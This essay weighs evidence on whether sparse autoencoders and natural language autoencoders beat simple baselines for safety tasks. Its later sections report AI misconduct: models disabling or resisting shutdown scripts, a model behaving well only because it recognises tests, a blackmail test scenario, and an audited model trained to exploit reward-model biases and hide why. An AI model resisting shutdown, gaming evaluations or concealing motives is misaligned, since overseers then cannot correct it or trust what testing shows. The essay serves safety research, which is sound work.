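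The practitioner would have picked SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets in some of these settings, yet the average test score didn't improve. The probes that did best on validation data evidently often did so by luck. One failure on shifted data clearly happened because a latent for the phrase "living room" didn't activate on the French translation of the phrase. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

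Ordinary probes can work with few labels, the setting where SAEs had seemed most promising because their latents are learned without labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. Pairing these with hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of an equally small number, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Doubling the positive set with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real examples. Spam is an easy concept, and most of the gain from extra negatives disappeared on text-message spam, which the probes hadn't trained on. Still, anyone who claims that SAEs help when positive examples are scarce should compare them with a probe trained on all the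 available negatives.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An SAE could lose to a probe even if splitting activations into a few directions is a good idea, because its encoder computes the combination of latents in one step and may get it wrong. Sparse coding, an older approach, searches for a good combination separately for each input, which takes more computation.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known directions to find out which part of an SAE was failing. The test used new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, a classifier might see concepts 1 and 2 together in training, and concepts 2 and 3, but be tested on 1 and 3. Given the true directions, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy even with 10,000 concepts. Results hardly improved when the researchers replaced an SAE's encoder with sparse coding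 but kept its learned directions, so the main fault was in those directions, known as the SAE's dictionary.

Sparse coding can also learn its own dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, this version beat a linear probe on the new combinations by 92% to 83%. With thousands of concepts, it learned poor directions too and fell behind the probe.

On eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79% accuracy, a linear probe 95.62% and an SAE 94.63%. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six. If sparse coding and the probe were equally good, one of them would still win at least six of the eight about 29% of the time. The paper's corrigendum adds the probe's margins of error, corrects the highlighting in a table and replaces standard deviations with standard errors, none of which changes these conclusions. With three runs,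 the standard error is the standard deviation divided by about 1.7, so the narrower margins don't mean the results vary less.

This work changes the method but keeps the same task and baseline. It is a reason to test better dictionaries, but existing SAEs lost again. The eight datasets also don't test whether sparse coding handles new combinations better in real language. Other researchers have taken up the idea, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares a new sparse-coding method with six SAE designs on the 113 datasets. A forecaster interested in practical use would also want the ordinary probe's score, since a method can beat every SAE and still do worse than the probe.

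### Steering

In the steering half of AxBench, a model answered ordinary instructions while each method was used to steer its answers toward a chosen concept. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, so 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

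Across two Gemma models, prompting averaged 0.894 and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, 0.615. Difference-in-means, which steers with the difference between two average activations, scored 0.239. SAEs scored 0.165, ahead of linear-probe directions at 0.098, although probes had been among the best detectors. Using labelled examples to choose the latents had greatly improved detection, but it made steering slightly worse. Wu and colleagues cautioned that poor automatic labels were partly responsible for the SAE results, because a badly labelled latent is tested on whether it produces the wrong concept.

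Another problem, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pointed out in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, is that a latent that responds to a concept in the text may do little to make the model write about it. For example, one latent responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up made the model repeat "school". They therefore turned up each latent on the neutral opening "In my experience," and checked whether the words associated with its direction became more likely. Keeping only the latents with a large effect raised the scores considerably. The figures below are for Gemma 2 9B. ReFT-r1 is a steering method that Wu and colleagues trained on labelled examples.

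| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues ran it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with only the selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but some of it appeared before they selected any features. At layer 31, rerunning the test accounts for three quarters of the rise. They suggest different instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. They took the other methods' scores from AxBench, and rerunning those tests might have raised some of those scores too.

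Selection is a useful change of method, but it also changes the set of cases. When a latent fails the check, its concept drops out of the SAE's average but stays in the other methods' averages. The higher score doesn't help someone who needs to steer toward one of the missing concepts. Selection also isn't a solved problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that none of the existing selection methods it tested improved consistently with more of their top-ranked latents.

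In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tackled the poor labels in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched latents to the tags people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, the SAE scores on several forums came close to LoRA's score in AxBench. SAEs beat difference-in-means, which supports the claim in the paper's full title that they "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still did better than SAEs.

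This study again changes both the method and the cases. Choosing and labelling the latents now also takes labelled data, which removes part of the SAE's original appeal. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new concepts, and its score improved, perhaps because the labels were simpler. They didn't rerun LoRA, which might have improved as well. The study is good evidence that bad labels explain much of the SAEs' poor performance in AxBench, but only weak evidence that SAEs steer as well as LoRA.

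Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark on steering a model toward a particular language, in which difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to ordinary activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. The two versions worked at different layers of the model, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models fail questions about hazardous biology. To be sure that a model knew an answer before they tried to remove that knowledge, they kept only the multiple-choice questions it got right in all 24 orders of the four options. For one model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

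Setting a biology latent to zero made no noticeable difference, but forcing it to a negative value whenever it fired made the model give wrong answers. The researchers compared the second approach, using 10 to 50 latents, with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on dangerous text and tries to preserve them on ordinary text. Both could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE edits did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, but appeared to do less damage to the model's predictions of general web text.

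Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs would have to improve to be comparable with fine-tuning. A forecaster who had tested for only one of the two side effects could have reached the opposite conclusion. Neither method clearly made a model forget, either. The SAE edit leaves the weights, and so the knowledge, intact. After RMU, one model chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%, which looks more like disruption than lost knowledge. For the same model, SAE edits worked just as well when the researchers used random directions instead of the latents' own, so the SAE may have been useful there mainly for detecting when to intervene.

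A follow-up is titled *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Even if the method works, a forecaster still has to ask whether it works better than RMU and what side effects it has.

### Where SAEs may have an advantage

Kantamneni and colleagues mention one clear win for SAEs. When labelled data was scarce, switching off SAE latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns programmers use to search text). Smith and colleagues considered this a niche case, since "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

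In a more ambitious example, Marks and his colleagues worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They read the descriptions of the SAE latents it used and removed the ones related to gender. An ordinary probe would have required a dataset in which gender and profession were unrelated, but their method didn't. Later work found that deleting gendered words also did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but argues that the approach could still matter for subtler problems. For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that says what it believes from one that says what its users believe. A commenter replied that they didn't expect this problem to arise in practice if researchers put serious effort into creating the data, as they would into interpretability.

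Marks also argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, so their failure in the probing studies is only weak evidence about whether SAEs have found a model's real concepts. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a clear gap suggests the SAEs missed the right concept. The disagreement matters less for a practical forecast. If SAEs lose to a probe, that counts against the claim that they will improve the detection of harmful requests, whatever the reason for the loss.

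### How a missing baseline biases a forecast

Suppose a paper reports that a new SAE-based filter classifies 90% of requests correctly, compared with 80% for an older SAE, but doesn't test a linear probe, which would have scored 95%. Despite the reported ten-point gain, switching from the probe to the new filter would double the number of errors, from 500 to 1,000 in every 10,000 requests. If only 5% of requests are harmful, even a filter that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

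Leaving out a rival biases the forecast in the method's favor. To be the best, a method must beat every rival, so adding one can only lower its chance of winning or leave it unchanged.

The record of earlier interpretability methods suggested a 20% probability that the new filter will beat the best simple method on this task. If a jump from 80% to 90% is twice as likely when this claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 33% (odds of 0.5), as it did after Anthropic's demonstrations. A reader who mistakes the older SAE for the best available alternative might put the probability at 80%. When someone runs the probe, the claim turns out to be false, so the 33% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.11 and the 80% forecast gets 0.64.

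Leaving out the comparison is also evidence against the claim. Probes are easy to run, and a team whose method lost to one may be tempted not to report it. Suppose teams publish the comparison 80% of the time when their method would win and 40% of the time when it would lose. A missing comparison then has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of one third. If the omission is independent of the reported score, given whether the claim is true, the odds fall from 0.5 to 0.17 and the probability falls to 14%, which is below the starting point despite the good result. The odds should fall less for a paper from 2023, when few SAE papers included such comparisons and leaving them out revealed little.

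### Reading a paper that lacks the comparison

1. Before looking at the results, write down what a competent person would use for the task today. Include a prompt, a linear probe, a search of the training data and doing nothing, wherever each makes sense.
2. Look for a score that someone else has published for one of these rivals on the same data. If there is none and the data are public, run the rival. A probe or a prompt may take only an afternoon.
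3. Count the labelled examples that the new method used, including any that helped to choose or label its latents. The rival should get the same number.
4. Check that each method could use the same parts of the text and the same layers of the model.
5. Find out how many versions of each method the team tried, and whether it picked the winner on validation data or on the test itself.
6. Treat scores copied from an earlier paper with caution, especially if the new team's rerun of the old method gave a different number.
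7. Make sure that the averages cover the same cases. If the new method skipped the concepts it couldn't handle, rescore its rivals without them or count the skipped ones as failures.
8. For a detector, ask how it does on unfamiliar data and how many false alarms it raises. For steering or unlearning, ask what else changed and whether the effect lasts.
9. Add up the cost of training, labelling, running and checking the method, including people's time, and divide it by the number of tasks that will share it.
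10. If the best rival's score is still unknown, choose a likelihood ratio for its absence, write down the reason and lower the forecast accordingly.

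## Revising the forecast when results are mixed

By the spring of 2025, SAEs had done worse than simpler methods on several tasks and better on a few narrow ones, and they had helped researchers notice things they weren't looking for. Few of these results concerned the exact task in any given forecast. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result justified a large update, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs, but the results together led them to move to other research. A forecaster also has to combine these results, without counting the same bad news more than once.

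### From 33% to 6% or 11%

After Anthropic's demonstrations, the illustrative forecast put the chance at 33% that an SAE-based method would beat well-tuned alternatives on one named task by the end of 2025. In this example, the task is detecting when a model underperforms on purpose. By March 2025, SAEs had done worse than alternatives on three other tasks: detecting harmful requests, steering and, less clearly, removing dangerous knowledge.

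These losses bear on the named task only through whatever the tasks have in common. If SAEs are going to win on the named task, they are probably good at other things too, so let the probability of a loss elsewhere be 0.45. If they aren't going to win, let it be 0.9. Each loss then has a likelihood ratio of one half, and three independent losses give

$$0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.0625, \qquad \frac{0.0625}{1.0625} \approx 6\%$$

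But the losses weren't independent. All three studies used Google's Gemma models, Arthur Conmy worked on two of the studies, and an SAE with a poor dictionary would probably do badly at all three tasks. If the three losses therefore count as two independent ones, the odds fall only to 0.125 and the forecast to 11%.

A simple model can produce a figure like 11%. Suppose SAEs are either broadly useful and win on 70% of tasks, or a niche tool and win on 10%. A forecaster who gives "broadly useful" a 39% chance expects a win on the named task with probability 0.39 × 0.7 + 0.61 × 0.1, or 33%. A loss is three times as likely if SAEs are a niche tool (0.9 against 0.3), so each loss divides the odds of broad usefulness by three.

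| Losses on other tasks | Chance that SAEs are broadly useful | Chance of a win on the named task | The same chance if losses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| 2 | 7% | 14% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 11% | 6% |

Three losses make it very unlikely that SAEs are broadly useful, but they still have a modest chance of winning on an untried task, because even a niche tool wins sometimes. In this model that chance never falls below 10%. A win changes the forecast more than a loss does. One win multiplies the odds of broad usefulness by seven, which after three losses would raise its probability from 2% to 14%. A win on a task that someone chose because it suited SAEs, such as recognising regular expressions, should raise the probability much less, since a niche tool would probably win there too.

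The error from ignoring overlap grows with the number of results. Treating ten losses with a ratio of one half each as independent would lower the forecast from 33% to about 0.05%, while the model above would leave it at 10%. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many people make this mistake, so their beliefs swing too far when they hear the same story retold. Each failed SAE comparison produced posts and summaries that repeated the earlier failures.

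### What Nanda and Marks disagreed about

In the discussion under the March 2025 post, Neel Nanda explained that the harmful-request study was only one reason he had changed his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, and SAEs had turned out to have many defects. Some latents merged separate concepts, some failed to activate when a more specific latent did, some concepts had no latent, and latents often missed text that fitted their labels. The few successes seemed contrived or consisted of discovering things, and Nanda thought good uses would have been easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

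Failed tasks and known defects are partly the same evidence, because a dictionary that lacks a concept will fail at tasks that need it. The scarcity of clear wins adds more evidence, because researchers like to publish wins. If wins were rare in published work, they were probably rarer among all attempts. In the model above, a broadly useful method would lose five tasks in a row about once in 400 tries, while a niche tool would do so more than half the time.

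Marks objected that a sparse probe, which uses only a few latents, tests whether classifiers transfer better when they rely on a few concepts, not how well an SAE splits activations. Suppose a sparse probe would lose to an ordinary one with probability 0.7 if the SAE were perfect and 0.95 if it were poor. A loss would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.74 and lower a forecast that SAEs decompose activations well only from 33% to 27%, though it would nearly settle whether SAEs improve this particular detector.

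Smith and colleagues partly agreed and wrote that they had become less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But the objection doesn't apply to their ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, which also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. That probe could use everything the SAE had kept, so the SAE had evidently lost or distorted something relevant. This is modest evidence against a complete decomposition.

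Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer another explanation for the losses on shifted data. They think several sets of latents looked equally good on the training data, which couldn't determine which set would still work elsewhere. They see this as a reason to train and test SAEs under better constraints rather than discard them.

Marks also argued that a strong baseline may count against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. When semantic search of the training data did well in his auditing game, he lowered his estimate of the whole field because people needed less help from interpretability than he had thought. He mostly moved credit from SAEs to linear probes, another interpretability method, when probes found the same accidental patterns in datasets as SAE latents did. He doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier,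 so by his accounting the harmful-request result counts against the whole field.

He is right that when a prompt beats an SAE, the result also counts against other interpretability methods, but it still counts against SAEs. A forecaster should lower the forecasts for both SAEs and the next interpretability method. Counting SAEs as one more failure lowers the general base rate only from 20% to 18%, but that assumes new methods face the same competition as earlier ones. Prompting improves as models get better at following instructions, so a new method now has a stronger baseline to beat than saliency maps did, and starting at 15% might be fairer. One researcher who had worked on DeepMind's early experiments told Marks that he had become less hopeful about interpretability as a whole, but still thought SAEs had underperformed for the effort the field had put into them.

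Researchers still disagree about which tasks to choose. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that people can usually train away a problem they can see in a model's behaviour. He therefore expects ordinary machine learning to do better than interpretability at building classifiers, resisting jailbreaks and steering from examples. Interpretability has a better chance when people can't collect the right data. For example, if every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital. In a more worrying case, two models behave identically on every available test, but one is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm.

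If Marks is right, SAEs would probably have lost most of the 2025 comparisons however good they were, so those losses should have likelihood ratios closer to 1. For the practical claim, Nanda's reply that people care about detecting harmful intent is still the stronger argument. It is easy to find excuses after a loss, so Marks's list is most useful for future tests, where supporters of SAEs can't say critics picked the wrong tasks.

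Marks asks only that interpretability methods outperform the alternatives in a fair comparison, even on a toy problem. He applies this standard to his own work in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, where he says he will worry that his method for removing gender from a classifier is just "fancy token deletion" until someone shows a task where it succeeds and deleting words fails.

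### Which forecasts should fall most

The probability that SAEs will yield a complete dictionary of a model's concepts should fall furthest. A complete dictionary requires SAEs to miss nothing, and the defects are direct evidence that they miss a great deal. Smith and colleagues doubted that a single true set of concepts exists. Marks agreed that anyone who valued SAEs as a step toward enumerative safety, the plan to check every feature of a model, probably had a big update to make. A combined likelihood ratio of one eleventh seems reasonable here, and it would lower a 10% forecast to 1%.

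The forecast that SAEs will help people generate hypotheses should fall much less. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but said that they lose to probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. Suppose a forecaster had given this use a 50% chance. Losses at detection and steering are nearly as likely if SAEs are good at discovery as if they aren't, so suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Three such losses lower the forecast to 34%, and one good discovery with a ratio of 2 brings it back to 51%. In DeepMind's own study, an SAE latent revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, which is a candidate for such a discovery.

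The claim that SAEs are the best tool for discovery warrants a lower probability. One participant in the exchange compared them to clustering, an older way of sorting data into groups without labels, and thought it unclear whether they beat methods that use only a model's text and need no expensive training. In June 2026, a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called SAEs a valuable tool. But continued use is weak evidence that SAEs are better than the alternatives, because a team that has already invested in training SAEs has good reason to keep using them.

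How much this matters for the agenda depends on what people wanted from it. Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He attributed most of the rest to checking how a model reaches its answers when no dataset can separate good reasoning from bad. The losses on harmful requests, steering and unlearning don't directly test that use, so someone who shares his view has less reason to lower their estimate of the agenda's value than someone who hoped for better classifiers.

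### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up the complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. Its projects now normally start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, and the team tracks progress on that problem with a task it can measure on today's models. DeepMind calls this a "proxy task" as a reminder that success on it isn't the real goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a proxy task that would show whether they have found anything true and useful.

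Nanda said in his talk that he had learned little about SAEs in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve their reconstruction scores. The team learned much more once it asked what SAEs could do. His main example of the new approach came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in its usual tests because it often recognised that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. DeepMind adds that SAEs did no better than this subtraction, although in 2024 the team would have expected SAEs to make such steering easier.

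DeepMind also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with such an instruction, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

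Others have called for a similar change. Stephen Casper argued on the podcast AXRP (2023) that safety researchers put too much of their interpretability effort into basic understanding, and that engineering tasks would give better signals of progress. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside the field, while keeping room for exploration.

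The change makes the field easier to forecast because more projects will produce a score, but it also makes the wording of a forecast more important. DeepMind's new scope includes reading a model's reasoning and other work that doesn't examine the model's internals, so the forecast that "interpretability will help detect deception" could now come true without SAEs, probes or any other use of activations.

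### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) of OpenAI thinks the field shouldn't abandon the more ambitious goal of full understanding. He compares simpler methods to debugging a program by printing one value at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture may mislead. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

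Gao wants clear measures of progress. One is the size of the smallest circuit, a set of connected parts inside a model, that can still produce a behaviour after researchers neutralise everything outside it. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because his team trained special models to be easy to interpret, as he acknowledges. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests his team can devise.

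A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model, and that someone who settles for good partial answers is in effect doing pragmatic work. Another wanted to call any work "promising" if it might succeed with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate ambitious work as more robust to deceptive models than pragmatic work, but note that the results of ambitious work still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

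SAE results can't settle this argument, because an SAE losing to a probe in 2025 is weak evidence about whether anyone will fully explain a small model by 2030, particularly with another method. Gao's hope for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, could become a scorable forecast if someone named the test and the date. DeepMind concedes that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, so the dispute is largely about how many people should do that work.

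### When a test task becomes a target

Researchers who work hard enough at a test task may learn to pass it without solving the problem it stands for. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of admissions and still miss a model that deceives strategically. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a broader claim only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail on the real problem.

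One possible explanation of this kind for the Sonnet 4.5 result is that the direction researchers subtracted affected more than the model's recognition of tests, and so caused bad behaviour that the model would never have shown in real use. DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but worth checking. One check is to subtract other directions of the same size and see whether misaligned behaviour rises as much.

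A forecaster should therefore give less weight to success on a task as more teams tune their methods for it. Suppose that on a new task, a method that would help with the real problem succeeds 60% of the time and a method that wouldn't help succeeds 10% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 6. After a year of tuning, those figures might be 90% and 50%, which would lower the ratio to 1.8. A second test that nobody has tuned for can restore some of the lost information. The problem is worse for reconstruction error, because SAE training minimises it directly.

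### Over-correction

Disappointed forecasters can overreact too. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found that people changed their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. The pattern appeared in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. A loss on one dataset is weak evidence about a research agenda, so forecasters should be especially careful not to overreact to it.

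They can check for this before a result arrives. The average of the possible revised forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the current forecast. At 33%, with the probabilities used earlier, the next comparison on another task has a 75% chance of being a loss, which would lower the forecast to 20%. It has a 25% chance of being a win, which would raise the forecast to 73%:

$$0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.73 \approx 0.33$$

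Someone who accepts those chances but plans to drop to 5% after a loss would have to rise to 118% after a win, which is impossible. Either the planned drop is too large or they actually expected SAEs to win much more often.

Over-correction can also come from treating every current defect as permanent. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They pointed to Matryoshka SAEs, in which a fairly small change to the training loss greatly reduces two of the defects Nanda had listed: merged concepts, and latents that fail to activate when a more specific one does. The team stopped making SAEs a priority but still expected them to be useful in some situations, so a reader who concluded that SAEs were worthless went further than the team did.

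The best protection is to write down the likelihood ratios before seeing the results. A forecaster whose estimate was 11% in March 2025 might have written the following list for the rest of the year. Each row starts from 11%. The ratios are judgments that others can dispute.

| Possible result | Likelihood ratio | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An SAE beats well-tuned baselines on another safety task that critics helped to choose | 5 | 38% |
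| A new design fixes a known defect, but nobody tests it on a practical task | 1.2 | 13% |
| A new SAE has a lower reconstruction error | 1 | 11% |
| SAE probes lose on another classification task with a Gemma model | 0.9 | 10% |
| A simple method matches one of the few existing SAE wins | 0.8 | 9% |
| An SAE loses on a task that its supporters chose beforehand | 0.4 | 5% |

If sparse autoencoders lose again on a Gemma model, the likelihood ratio is near 1 because the forecaster already expects that result. A loss on a task that supporters chose matters more, since they can't blame the choice of task. After any result, the forecaster should reconsider the remaining ratios before using them, because the next result may partly repeat the same evidence.

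The list should also cover the possibility that nothing happens. Suppose that, if the claim is true, there is an even chance that someone demonstrates the win by the end of August. If nobody has done so by then, the likelihood ratio is one half, and the forecast falls from 11% to 6%.

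## Applying the checks to two methods of 2026

In 2026, two methods drew the kind of attention that SAEs had drawn in 2024. In May, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers can already read most neurons directly. For each method, a forecaster can ask what the demonstration shows, what the researchers compared the method with, and what result would count as failure.

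### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA resembles an SAE, except that a piece of text takes the place of the sparse code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, about 500 tokens long. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to recover the original activation. (Here "an activation" means the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer.)

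The two copies train together to make the average reconstruction error small. If h is the activation, V the verbaliser, z the text it writes and R the reconstructor, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the true activation as the target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to lower reconstruction error more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's language from drifting too far from its starting point.

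The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the variance of the activations. For example, if the loss is 0.15 and the variance is 0.5, the fraction is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss doesn't reward truth, insight or even readability. When the team started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it, a prompt they acknowledge "deliberately leads the witness". The explanations therefore sounded like thoughts before reconstruction training began, so a forecaster should give the method no credit for that resemblance.

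### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Researchers can check its written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but the model may not write its suspicions down. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and has the chance to blackmail him. In one run, Claude declined and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

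To measure this more broadly, the team picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had a language model judge whether it referred to being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 26% of transcripts were flagged on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

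These percentages are hard to interpret because one flag among 50 explanations is enough to flag a transcript. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The observed noise was about that size. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than Claude's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 tokens were rarely near the sentence where Claude voiced its suspicion.

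Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They steered Claude's activations toward or away from "being tested", and the measured rate rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate fell or stayed level on all eleven, although several differences were within noise.

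Neither check shows that the verbaliser reads a model's belief that it is being tested. Steering adds a direction for "being tested" to the activations that the verbaliser reads, so it shows only that the verbaliser can name that direction. Rewriting a prompt removes exam-like wording, so a verbaliser that responded only to wording would also pass. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare tests with one another, and the evidence supports that use.

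They don't claim that only an NLA could do this. Asking Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from a test might also work, as might a linear probe. They prefer the NLA to asking because Claude might not work out the answer until asked, or might lie. Those are good reasons to expect the NLA to do better, but a forecaster would want to see all three methods scored on the same transcripts.

### The auditing game

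The auditing result comes closer to the comparisons that SAE research lacked in 2024. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

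The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it didn't know about the published game. Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the target, search its training data, use an SAE or use an NLA. Spotting the chocolate wasn't enough to win, because the agent's report had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

| What the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
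|---|---|
| No training data | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| All the training data | Wins rose |
| Only the first-stage data, including the invented study | No benefit, because searching already worked well |

The figure of under 3% includes auditors with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

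The SAE in this comparison had trained only on general text. In earlier experiments, auditors had succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data and failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked the invented documents. The team also withheld those documents from the NLA's training, which makes the test fairer. But the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study. This advantage is legitimate, because an auditor of a real model could make such a copy too, but it leaves open whether a given explanation came from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights. A useful control would feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbaliser. If its explanations still mentioned reward models, the activations couldn't be the source.

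The choice of layer matters more for forecasts. The team trained both tools just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through included some of the target's habits but no mention of reward models. Someone auditing a model with an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose, and would have to train several NLAs or accept a lower chance of success.

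At a 12% success rate, ten independent audits would include at least one success 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰), but most of the reports would be wrong, and the auditor would have no answer key to check them against. That may be enough for an investigator who can easily test each hypothesis, but it wouldn't be enough to certify that a model has no hidden motive.

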